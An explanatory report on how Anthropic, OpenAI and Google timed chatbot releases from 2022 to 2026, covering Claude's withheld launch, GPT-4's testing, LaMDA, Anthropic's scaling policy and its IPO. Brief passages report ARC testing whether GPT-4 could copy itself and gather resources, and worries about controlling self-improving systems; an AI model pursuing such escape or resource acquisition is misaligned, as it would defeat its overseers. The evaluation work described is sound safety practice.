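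| Anthropic first builds the capacity to serve it | 30 September 2022 | Race delayed by 2 months |
| No Claude, and OpenAI launches before the holidays anyway | 30 November 2022 | No change |
| No Claude, and OpenAI waits until after the holidays | 1 February 2023 | Race started 2 months early |
| No Claude, and OpenAI launches a chatbot with GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Race started about 3½ months early |

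The first two rows support Amodei's claim that "probably the world gained a few months". The dates of Claude's training and ChatGPT's launch are reasonably firm, so the gain could not have been much more than half a year and could easily have been less. If the race is dated from mid-November, when OpenAI started hurrying, each figure is two weeks shorter.

Amodei's estimate also assumes that an early Claude would have caused the same excitement, which is uncertain. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022, and The Verge reports that it generated virtually no buzz. ChatGPT succeeded as a free service that anyone could open in a browser. If Anthropic had sold Claude only to a few companies in July 2022, the public might have ignored it, in which case holding it back gained nothing. An impressive free version would probably have attracted attention fairly soon, even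 from a little-known start-up, but Anthropic was the least prepared of the companies involved to run one.

The estimates for a world without Claude are weaker. Critics can say that Anthropic brought the race forward by up to about four months if OpenAI would otherwise have released a chatbot with GPT-4 at the end of March. But Reuters reports only that OpenAI officials considered the March date at one point. Andrew Mayne, who hosted the podcast, recalled that anything not out by a certain point in November would usually wait until February. Turley saw this more as a rule for big technology companies and said that OpenAI was more flexible, so a December launch is also possible.

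The fears that The Verge mentions were about new bots from several companies, not just Anthropic. Without Claude, a rumour about any of the others might have had the same effect.

If the last three rows of the table are equally likely, the average loss is a little under two months. Nobody has evidence for those odds, but this rough calculation shows how much the "up to four months" figure shrinks once other outcomes get some weight. The average is still a loss because the race doesn't start earlier without Claude than with it in any of these outcomes.

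The lost months may have had a benefit that isn't in the table. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, the public's first popular chatbot would have been much stronger. Releasing ChatGPT first gave schools, newspapers and governments three and a half months to adjust to a weaker model, as OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment is supposed to allow. Someone who fears sudden jumps in capability more than an early start could count the rushed launch as a small gain, although the investment it attracted also brought later jumps closer together.

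Amodei's claim is about Anthropic's decision that summer, when the model already existed, while his critics are judging the earlier decision to build it. Considering only the effect on timing, building Claude can only have hurt, so it needs some other benefit to justify it. The founders said that benefit was research.

### The safety work of 2022

Anthropic produced safety research while it was keeping Claude private. Its best-known work from that period is Constitutional AI, a variation on RLHF that it announced in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. In this method, developers write a short list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. A model then compares answers in place of people, using the same principles to choose between them.

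Cautious chatbots often met hostile questions with uninformative refusals, and Anthropic wanted to fix this. It reported that its models became better at handling such questions without becoming evasive. The method also needs far fewer human judgements about harmful text, and anyone can read the principles and dispute them.

The company lists other work from its first two years, including automated red teaming, using language models to write tests for other language models, and trying to work out what the parts of a neural network do. It argued that Constitutional AI and some related methods only work on large models. If that is right, its researchers could not have developed them at an institute that could only afford small models.

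This is real work, and other developers could read it. It is less clear whether it required keeping Claude private, because Anthropic did not specify which experiments used Claude and which used its other models. Keeping Claude private freed staff from looking after customers, but a release would not have prevented any of the experiments. Constitutional AI also made Claude a better product, so Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to develop the method anyway.

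Anthropic had about six months of private use of Claude between the end of spring and ChatGPT's launch. If building Claude brought the race forward by a little under two months, then to offset that, each of those six months had to produce safety research worth about nine days of extra time for the whole field. Research on a method that later chatbots were built on could meet that standard, but only research that would not have happened without Claude counts.

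Only Anthropic could use the time this way, so the quiet months were worth much less than the same number of months of public warning would have been.

### The commercial cost

Amodei told Kamath that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had probably ceded the lead in consumer AI. By the end of 2024, ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and brought in $4 billion in revenue, according to The Verge. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4, and coverage of GPT-4 overshadowed it.

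A six-month start might not have won Anthropic the consumer market. Anthropic had no consumer product, little name recognition and not enough capacity, while OpenAI was already building a chat interface and could have finished it quickly. Google and Facebook also had far more users to offer a chatbot to. Anthropic gave up a chance to lead the consumer market, but nobody can say how likely it was to succeed.

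Anthropic has since done well by selling to companies. Reuters reports that it spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, then moved ahead in late 2025 after a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code. OpenAI then put more effort into business software, and Anthropic's rapid growth demoralised some OpenAI staff. Whatever Anthropic lost by delaying Claude, it was one of the most valuable companies in its industry by the time it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

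Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, so comparisons need care. Anthropic records everything its customers pay, including the share that later goes to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI records what remains after paying Microsoft. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method overstates revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic says it follows established accounting practice.

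What the company gave up by delaying Claude also matters because people treat it as proof of sincerity. In 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper on how AI companies can show that they mean what they say about safety, and cited Claude's delay as a favourable example. Giving up a profitable launch is stronger evidence than a promise because the company loses money by doing it. This argument works only if the company knew at the time that it was giving up something valuable.

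In the summer of 2022, it was far from obvious that a chatbot would cause so much excitement. Chatbots had a poor reputation, and even the people who built ChatGPT expected only a few tens of thousands of users. If Anthropic's founders shared that view, they thought they were giving up little by keeping Claude private, and it is hard to see why they would have expected a minor product to set off an arms race. If they did foresee the excitement, they also foresaw much of what they were giving up, and Amodei deserves the credit he claims for both anticipating the race and accepting the commercial loss. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the decision had "real commercial consequences, but set the culture of the company". His claim about culture is easier to check than the founders' foresight, because Anthropic had to decide whether to release a stronger model many times after 2022,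 with a much better idea of what each delay would cost.

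## GPT-4 and Google's LaMDA: delayed for different reasons

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was already holding back a stronger model, GPT-4. It had finished training GPT-4 that August, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), but did not release it until 14 March 2023. Google had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, from the public for much longer. OpenAI said it delayed GPT-4 partly for fear of a race, while Google was worried about errors, bias and its reputation. Google still announced a public chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

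### Seven months of testing

OpenAI probably used "finished training" to mean the end of the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It kept adjusting GPT-4 with RLHF and other methods until the launch. It began recruiting outside experts in August to attack early versions, so it had a usable model with few safeguards well before the product was ready.

More than 50 experts took part in testing GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and other resources, and found it ineffective at both. But ARC could not train the model further for these tasks and did not have access to the final version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI ran its own attacks on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release.

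In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content. It also scored about 60% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, up from about 30% for an earlier version of GPT-4. The TruthfulQA result is better evidence of what the delay achieved, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed in much more than safety work.

Some of the improvement depended on ChatGPT being public. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on answers that ChatGPT's users had flagged as false. In the launch announcement, OpenAI said it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model using lessons from its testers and from ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2023). Releasing a weaker model helped OpenAI make the stronger one safer, in line with the reasoning behind its policy of iterative deployment.

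The card also gives six months for the safety work, although readers who quoted the passage at launch wrote eight. August to 14 March is between six and a half and seven and a half months, and OpenAI added in a footnote that it had tested some unfinished versions earlier. Some of the public also used GPT-4 before its official release. Microsoft confirmed on launch day that its Bing chatbot, introduced in February, had been running on a version of the model.

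### The acceleration forecasts

In the "Acceleration" section of the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI said it was concerned that releasing GPT-4 could lead developers to race each other, which could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and make powerful AI arrive sooner. OpenAI called this "acceleration risk" and said it was one reason for the six months of work before launch.

OpenAI then recruited forecasters, chosen for their records in forecasting competitions, to estimate how the timing and publicity of the launch, and the way it sold the model, would affect this risk. They predicted concrete indicators of acceleration and expected several changes to reduce it, including waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

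OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months, which would have moved the launch to September 2023, and it gave no reason for this. On publicity, it answered that recent launches had shown how little a quiet approach can achieve, "in particular when novel accessible capabilities are concerned," presumably referring to ChatGPT's low-key launch.

The passage also omits the number of forecasters, the indicators they predicted and the size of the effects they expected. Without the sizes, an outsider can learn very little from the result, because almost any delay would slow somebody down slightly. OpenAI had good reason to go ahead if waiting another six months would have set rivals back by a week, but if it would have set them back by four months, the launch is hard to reconcile with the fear OpenAI had just described.

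The date of the forecasts is also missing. Forecasters who answered before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 could not take it into account, and their answers were out of date by March 2023. Those who answered later would have known that Google was already hurrying, and still thought a delay would help.

It is also impossible to say how much of the delay was due to concern about acceleration risk, since the testing and retraining might have taken just as long anyway.

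Nobody can test the forecast about waiting, because OpenAI didn't wait. OpenAI could still publish the indicators and the predictions for the launch plan it chose, which would show whether the forecasters were good at this kind of question. It called the method experimental. It deserves some credit for asking outsiders about the race before a launch and for publishing an answer it didn't follow.

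### Meena and LaMDA

Google's chatbot began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who wanted to build a program that could hold a convincing conversation. The fullest account is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Fox Business' copy of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report. It draws on current and former employees, many of them anonymous.

Google first described the chatbot, then called Meena, in the paper *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). Google had trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. The paper shows Meena's replies beside those of other chatbots. In one example, somebody tells a friend that he lacks the voice for his favourite karaoke song, and the friend says this is harsh. Meena continued, "It's just an observation - it's not a criticism!" Cleverbot, an older program, answered with only the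 name of the person who had made the remark.

The Meena team wanted at least a limited release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2. According to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer (the design behind the GPT models), then joined De Freitas. They gave the system more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA.

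Google showed LaMDA to the public in May 2021, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two recorded conversations with it at the company's conference. In them, LaMDA spoke as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. The team behind Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, experimented with using LaMDA to answer their questions. Google also let a group of writers try a writing tool based on it. One of them, the novelist Robin Sloan, said it was impressive at first but let him down in countless small ways, according to *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023). LaMDA was therefore further from a useful product than its makers' enthusiasm suggests.

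Several scandals made Google more nervous. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users got it to express support for Hitler. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, left Google in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, which it denied. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, Google considered releasing a version of it in May 2022 but changed its mind when his claims caused controversy inside the company. Google later fired him and rejected his claims.

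Current and former employees told the Journal that these episodes made executives fear that a public chatbot could harm Google's reputation and its search advertising. Search brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60% of Alphabet's revenue, according to Fortune. A chatbot that invents facts is a bigger problem for a company that people rely on for correct answers than for a start-up with no reputation to lose. It might also answer questions without sending people to the websites and advertisements in search results.

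The least flattering explanation for Google's delay comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind whom the LaMDA team thanked in its paper *LaMDA* (2022). He said Google was unwilling "to undermine their existing revenue streams and business models", rather than cautious (*Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a press report from May 2023). Suleyman, who has reason to make Google look greedy and slow, later became head of AI at Microsoft and told a podcast that "LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT" (ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*).

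Better evidence comes from Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president of research. Four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, he told the Associated Press that Google shouldn't yet let people generate content in bulk without controls, and that it wouldn't be responsible to be the company driving that. Anthropic's explanations for delaying Claude all date from after ChatGPT's success, but Ghahramani could not have been making excuses for falling behind a product that hadn't been released. He was worried about misuse and bad information, and did not mention provoking rivals. Suleyman could still be right about what mattered most to Google's leaders, since both information quality and search revenue were reasons to wait.

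De Freitas and Shazeer grew tired of waiting. Pichai personally asked them to stay but wouldn't promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, which released chatbots that play famous or invented people. Like the Amodeis, they started a competitor to their former employer, but they left because they thought Google was too cautious, whereas the Amodeis had left OpenAI partly because they thought it was too careless.

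### Code red

On 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Employees had raised concerns about ChatGPT at a company meeting the week before, according to *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022). Executives were still cautious in public about new AI features (SiliconANGLE, *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot*, 2022).

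By January, Pichai had asked Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help. The New York Times saw a slide presentation with plans for more than 20 new products that year and a demonstration of search with chatbot features. Google also planned to create a faster route through its fairness and ethics reviews and to reconsider how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google told one team in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. The deadline was 100 days, according to Quartz's account of a later Wired investigation, in which the executive Sissie Hsiao recalled the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast".

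Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft was to present a version of its search engine, Bing, with OpenAI's technology built in. Fortune's *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (2023) treated the launch as an escalation. Google said it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products and, given the excitement, wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. It opened Bard to the public in March.

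Microsoft's and Google's February demonstrations both contained factual errors. After users reported disturbing conversations with the new Bing, Microsoft limited the length of chats. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and was using its partner's success to attack Google's main business, so it is an imperfect example of a rival panicking.

Google was still working at the faster pace that autumn, when Jon Victor of The Information reported that managers urged staff to work at "Bard speed". Lawyers could finish reviewing a new feature within a day, and teams prepared in a week what might once have taken three months.

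Google's alarm, the memo and the shorter reviews are well documented, and the memo names ChatGPT as the cause. How much sooner Google moved as a result is less certain. Elizabeth Reid, who worked on search, said the company had been running internal demonstrations of AI-generated answers since early 2022. ChatGPT brought Bard forward by only about two months if Google would otherwise have launched something at its May 2023 conference, but by far more if its leaders would have kept refusing, as they had for three years.

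The claim that the faster reviews were worse is also an inference. A lawyer may finish a review in a day because she skipped questions, or because the company told her to drop everything else. Nobody has published the number of faults Google's reviewers caught before and after the change. Google's willingness to accept more risk is stronger evidence of looser checks, because it concerns the standard itself rather than the time taken to apply it. The case is therefore strong evidence that a release makes rivals hurry, and good but weaker evidence that they then loosen their checks.

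### Popularity or capability?

ChatGPT probably taught Google little about what language models could do. Google already had LaMDA, developers had been using GPT-3.5 for months, and Character had released chatbots by LaMDA's creators. The accounts of Google's alarm mention no similar reaction to any of these. The public's enthusiasm was new, and within a week of the launch, Carpenter (2022) asked in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution* whether Google should be worried. Google therefore seems to have hurried mostly because ChatGPT was popular and threatened its search revenue.

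A chatbot still had to be capable, since people wouldn't have kept using one that talked nonsense. The analyst Dexter Thillien thought ChatGPT's answers were too inaccurate, outdated and expensive to seriously threaten Google's search business. Microsoft's plans probably added to the pressure on Google, but Google declared its code red before Microsoft and OpenAI announced their extended partnership in January, so that deal cannot explain the initial alarm.

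Soon after ChatGPT's launch, Lemoine predicted in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that Google would "bite the bullet and release LaMDA" if such a product became a real threat. He was right about the release, though he also expected LaMDA to beat ChatGPT easily.

Three years later OpenAI, which had the most popular chatbot, declared its own code red over Google's model Gemini. Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI would release a model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, and that ChatGPT still needed major improvements (Goldman (2025)). Its plan to respond with a stronger model suggests that capability mattered more than it had in 2022. Both companies reacted when a competitor threatened a product they already depended on.

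Google published a paper on Meena and showed LaMDA on stage, but neither set off anything like the reaction to ChatGPT. A lab worried about a race may therefore do less damage by describing a model to researchers than by giving the public a free chatbot. If its rivals already have similar models, holding back a launch mainly keeps them from seeing proof that people want the product.

### The two delays compared

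| | GPT-4 | Meena and LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | Safety testing and fear of a race | Safety, fairness and accuracy |
| Other likely reasons | Preparing the product | Protecting search revenue and reputation |
| Length | About 7 months | About 3 years from the Meena paper to Bard |
| Why it ended | OpenAI judged GPT-4 ready | ChatGPT succeeded |

OpenAI could point to measured improvements when it ended its delay. Google's models still made things up when it announced Bard. Google had given that problem as its reason for waiting, but it now had more to lose by waiting longer.

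Only OpenAI mentioned a race, yet its delay did little to prevent one. If it had launched GPT-4 in August 2022, the public would have had a stronger and less restrained model three months before ChatGPT. But OpenAI alarmed Google by releasing ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, while it was still testing GPT-4, so Google would have started hurrying even if OpenAI had never built GPT-4.

Google may have delayed the race for longer than Anthropic did, without trying to. If Google had released Meena in January 2020 and the public had liked it, the first popular chatbot would have arrived almost three years earlier. Sloan's disappointment with a later system makes that doubtful. More realistically, Google could have released LaMDA at the May 2022 conference, six months before ChatGPT. Anthropic delayed the race by five months at most when it held back Claude.

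## Anthropic and the release of the strongest model, 2022 to 2026

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that Opus, the largest version, outperformed rival models on most standard tests. This surprised some of the company's funders and supporters, who believed Dario Amodei had told them that Anthropic would train powerful models for safety research but release them only after a competitor had released something as strong. Anthropic never published such a rule. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it made a different pledge, to stop development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that pledge in February 2026.

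### What people say Amodei told them

The best-known witness is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors. People who read his remarks before they disappeared from the internet report that he sincerely believed Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. A critic of the company later wrote that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had formed the same belief. Both accounts are second-hand.

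After Claude 3 came out, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, wrote that he had talked with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in larger models and train some at or beyond the frontier, but would release only "second-best" ones. It would wait for another company to release a stronger model and then catch up. As he understood it, this would let Anthropic study strong models and stay relevant without contributing to a race.

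Anthropic was keeping the first Claude private at the time. Gwern wrote from memory more than a year later, but unlike Amodei, he had no late launch to justify. His account is some of the better evidence that Amodei was worried about a race in 2022.

Some Anthropic employees told a critic at a social event that the same idea was never an explicit commitment, though the company might in practice have been trying to follow it a couple of years earlier. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that before joining he had never thought the company was ruling out an advance on the state of the art. He had understood the strategy to be thinking carefully about when to release models and improving them for the sake of safety work. After Claude 3 launched, somebody asked Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. The company said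 no, and added that it believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond it.

### What Anthropic put on record

| Date | Statement | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Amodei, on a podcast: Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building far bigger models than others | A large lead in size, and deliberate hype |
| March 2023 | Anthropic, on its research: it aims to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" | Nothing specific |
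| Spring 2023 | A leaked pitch to investors: companies that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 will be too far ahead to catch | Nothing |
| August 2023 | Amodei, on another podcast: once ChatGPT had changed the situation, Anthropic did a lot "to stay on the frontier" | Nothing |
| September 2023 | The first RSP | Training or releasing a dangerous model without the required safeguards |

Critics regard the pitch as proof that Amodei told investors and his friends in AI safety different things. Gwern disagreed, since a company can train the strongest model and still release a weaker one. He imagined a stable market with two leaders, in which newcomers stay away because they know the leaders could release something better at any time. This reconciles the pitch with what Amodei told him. The pitch is harder to reconcile with the 2022 podcast, where Amodei said he wanted models "reasonably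 close to state of the art" for safety work, because a company that aims to be impossible to catch wants more than that.

### A promise, a policy or an impression

If Amodei made a promise, the people who received it had a right to rely on it, and Anthropic could not drop it without at least telling them. A policy is the company's current plan, which can change with circumstances, although the company should warn anyone it knows is relying on it. An impression may come only from what the listener hoped to hear.

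There is good evidence for a policy in 2022. Anthropic withheld Claude that year and gave a version of the same reasoning in its March 2023 statement, and some of its employees concede that this was roughly the plan. Gwern pointed out that Claude 1 and Claude 2 were weaker than GPT-4, as the policy would require. This is less convincing evidence, because the same would be true if Anthropic had not yet been able to match GPT-4.

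The evidence for a promise is much weaker. Nobody has produced a written promise or quoted Amodei closely enough to show that he committed the company. Still, several well-informed people believed there was one, which makes simple mishearing less likely. Anthropic also had something to gain from that belief, because researchers and donors who feared a race were more willing to help a lab they thought was staying out of one.

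Changed circumstances justify part of what Anthropic did. Holding a model back to avoid a race makes little sense once a rival has released something comparable, as OpenAI had by March 2023. Amodei even said publicly, seven months before Claude 3, that Anthropic had responded by trying to stay on the frontier. But this defence justifies matching rivals but not overtaking them, because ChatGPT's success made it no less likely that a stronger model would prompt the others to hurry. A passing remark on a podcast was also a poor way to tell an investor that the plan he had backed was over. The charge that Anthropic broke a promise is unproven, but there is better evidence for the lesser charge that it let supporters go on believing in a policy it had abandoned.

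### Did releasing Claude 3 do harm?

People disagreed at first about whether Claude 3 was ahead. Opus did much better than GPT-4 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but the margin on most other tests was small, and OpenAI's improved GPT-4 of November 2023 beat Opus on some tests. Defenders concluded that Anthropic had barely moved the frontier. Critics replied that this was a weak defense, because Anthropic had either passed its rivals or exaggerated when it said it had.

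The argument about harm depends on how OpenAI would respond to Claude 3. In one version, OpenAI releases its next model three months early. It can't cut training time, because the new model has to beat Claude 3, so it would have to shorten safety evaluations or product testing. A shortened evaluation in 2024 might do no damage, since few people thought the next model could cause a catastrophe, but OpenAI might then shorten the evaluations of later models that could.

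Defenders answered that such a small lead gave OpenAI little reason to do any of this, especially as Google had already published results for its strongest model, Gemini Ultra. They also thought Anthropic's position among the leading labs had improved its rivals' behaviour. OpenAI adopted its own safety framework within months of the first RSP. But the outside evaluators who later became METR had helped develop the idea behind the RSP, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit.

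OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024 and presented it as stronger than Opus on most tests. Under the policy Gwern described, Anthropic would have kept Opus to itself for about ten weeks. Nobody has shown that Claude 3 changed GPT-4o's release date or how it was tested. A ten-week wait for one model is minor, but the dispute was about whether Anthropic would wait each time. Anthropic regularly claimed the lead with its later releases.

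### A rule based on danger

The RSP bases release decisions on how much harm a model could do and which safeguards are in place, regardless of whether the model is better than its competitors. Anthropic could therefore release the best model in the world if it was harmless enough, whereas the older rule Gwern described would make it wait. The older rule would permit the release of a dangerous model that was only the second best, but the RSP would forbid it until Anthropic had adequate safeguards.

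The pledge in the 2023 version worked as follows.

1. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It put its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what someone could do with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed an early ability to act on its own.
2. It tested a model for signs of the next level after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods), and at least every three months.
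3. Each level came with security measures, to stop anyone stealing the model, and deployment measures, to stop users misusing it.
4. If a model was reaching a level whose measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until they were.
5. It would define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, so that it could not invent the next standard after seeing what it had built.

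The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe with AI. Otherwise, other companies' dangerous models would not justify Anthropic releasing one. The aim was to prevent a "race to the bottom", in which each lab uses another's conduct to excuse its own.

Hubinger thought that the RSP made Anthropic's strategy clear, since it explained when the company would stop and so implied that it would otherwise go ahead. Some readers already believed that Anthropic would stay at or behind the frontier, and they read the RSP as an additional limit. The text is compatible with both readings, which is a fair criticism of a document meant to settle what the company would do.

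In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy worked as intended, since the safeguards were ready and Anthropic did not have to pause. But Anthropic had also been revising the policy, and critics complained that it had quietly dropped the requirement to define the next level in advance, a commitment to plan for pauses, and some protection against theft by insiders. From October 2024 the policy also allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

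### The end of the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic stopped basing its decisions on AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and now asks whether it can make a "strong argument" that it has a given risk under control. It separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks governments should require of the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are not commitments, and a risk report every three to six months.

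What Anthropic will do by itself now depends on its competitors.

| Anthropic's position | What it says it will do |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | Make the strong argument, and delay if it can't |
| Its rivals have strong safeguards | At least match them, or try to |
| It has no significant lead, and a close rival has weaker safeguards | No commitment to delay |

Critics thought the last situation was the most likely. Anthropic had written in 2023 that a rival's recklessness was no excuse, but in 2026 such recklessness could release it from the duty to stop.

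Anthropic's leaders also judge both conditions. They decide whether the company's lead is significant, although they can't see their rivals' unreleased models, and whether their own argument is strong. The one new check is that the board and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the risk report if the leaders rely heavily on the claim that a model adds little to the danger rivals already pose.

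Version 3.0 also did not include cyberattacks as a separate category. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview later that year largely because of its hacking ability, so the decision did not come from a threshold in the policy.

According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and defended the new version, also saw an advantage in risk reports that cannot block a release, because staff have less reason to soften a bad finding if they know it will not automatically stop the company.

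Whether a lone pause makes things worse depends on how much it influences others. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic leads at the critical moment and 30% if a less careful rival does, and each is equally likely to lead. The overall risk is then 25%. If a pause raises the rival's chance of leading to 80%, the risk rises to 28%, and Anthropic is right that pausing alone makes things worse. But if the pause also persuades governments or other labs to adopt precautions that cut this risk by a fifth, it falls to 22.4%. With these invented numbers, a pause is worthwhile if it leads to precautions that cut the risk by about 11% or more, whichever lab leads.

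The critics' most damaging answer to Anthropic's argument is that the company could have made the same argument in 2023. A pause was always likely to be expensive, and rivals were always likely to carry on, but a pledge to pause only matters under those conditions. OpenAI could also use the argument about Anthropic, as could anyone who thinks competitors are worse. If every lab accepts it, none of them stops. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the leading team likewise takes precautions only as far as its lead allows. Anthropic's 2023 pledge was an attempt to avoid this pattern, which the 2026 version largely accepts.

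Between the two versions, rivals had caught up, it had become harder to establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and few governments had made similar safeguards compulsory. It is also more honest for a company to withdraw a pledge it knows it would break under pressure. These are good reasons to revise a policy. But people had chosen jobs and supported Anthropic partly because of the pledge, and the company had written it down, unlike the remarks about the frontier. The charge of a broken commitment is therefore considerably stronger here, even for someone who thinks the new policy is wiser.

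Anthropic had not restored the pledge by late October 2026, when Amodei defended the new version as necessary for flexibility. In November, former employee Shaya Zarkesh still listed the pledge's removal among his complaints. Anthropic now decides case by case whether to delay, and it later postponed training its next large model.

### The share prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its IPO. In it, the company says it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could make some investors value the shares less. The prospectus uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is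 to help humanity* (2026), but Anthropic also says it can't assure investors that it will achieve that purpose.

Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that it may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after deployment and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It also warns that AI systems that help build their successors could produce new models too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

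The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before selling shares. Disclosing a danger also makes a company harder to sue over it later, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect. The business plan is more informative. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of the plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI with less and less human work. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this, so the plan depends on a process that the company says could advance faster than its safety checks.

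Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. This matches version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which pausing alone makes sense only for a company with a clear lead.

Public shareholders can't force Anthropic to release models faster. The seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, and they keep it until about three years after the number of remaining founders falls below three. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The founders' control also makes them responsible if Anthropic releases a model too early, because shareholders can't outvote them.

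The financial pressure comes from Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power. Estimates of these commitments range from the $475 billion cited by The New Republic to the roughly $800 billion counted by Mowshowitz, and the company must pay much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Payments under its agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary alone will reach about $3.1 billion a month.

Anthropic held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and three months of those payments would use about 7% of it. The company would also keep selling its existing models during a delay, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. A delay of a few months would therefore be costly but affordable. The larger danger is falling behind, because many customers have no long-term contract and could move to a rival with a better model.

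### The break with former allies

For most of its history, Anthropic could count on the support of people who worked on AI safety outside the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many early employees came from that community. By the time Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, some prominent members of the community saw the company as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI.

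Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he thought it more cautious, and resigned in September. He said publicly that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Hubinger agreed with part of Coxon's warning. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling systems smarter than people. He considered the risk from current models low.

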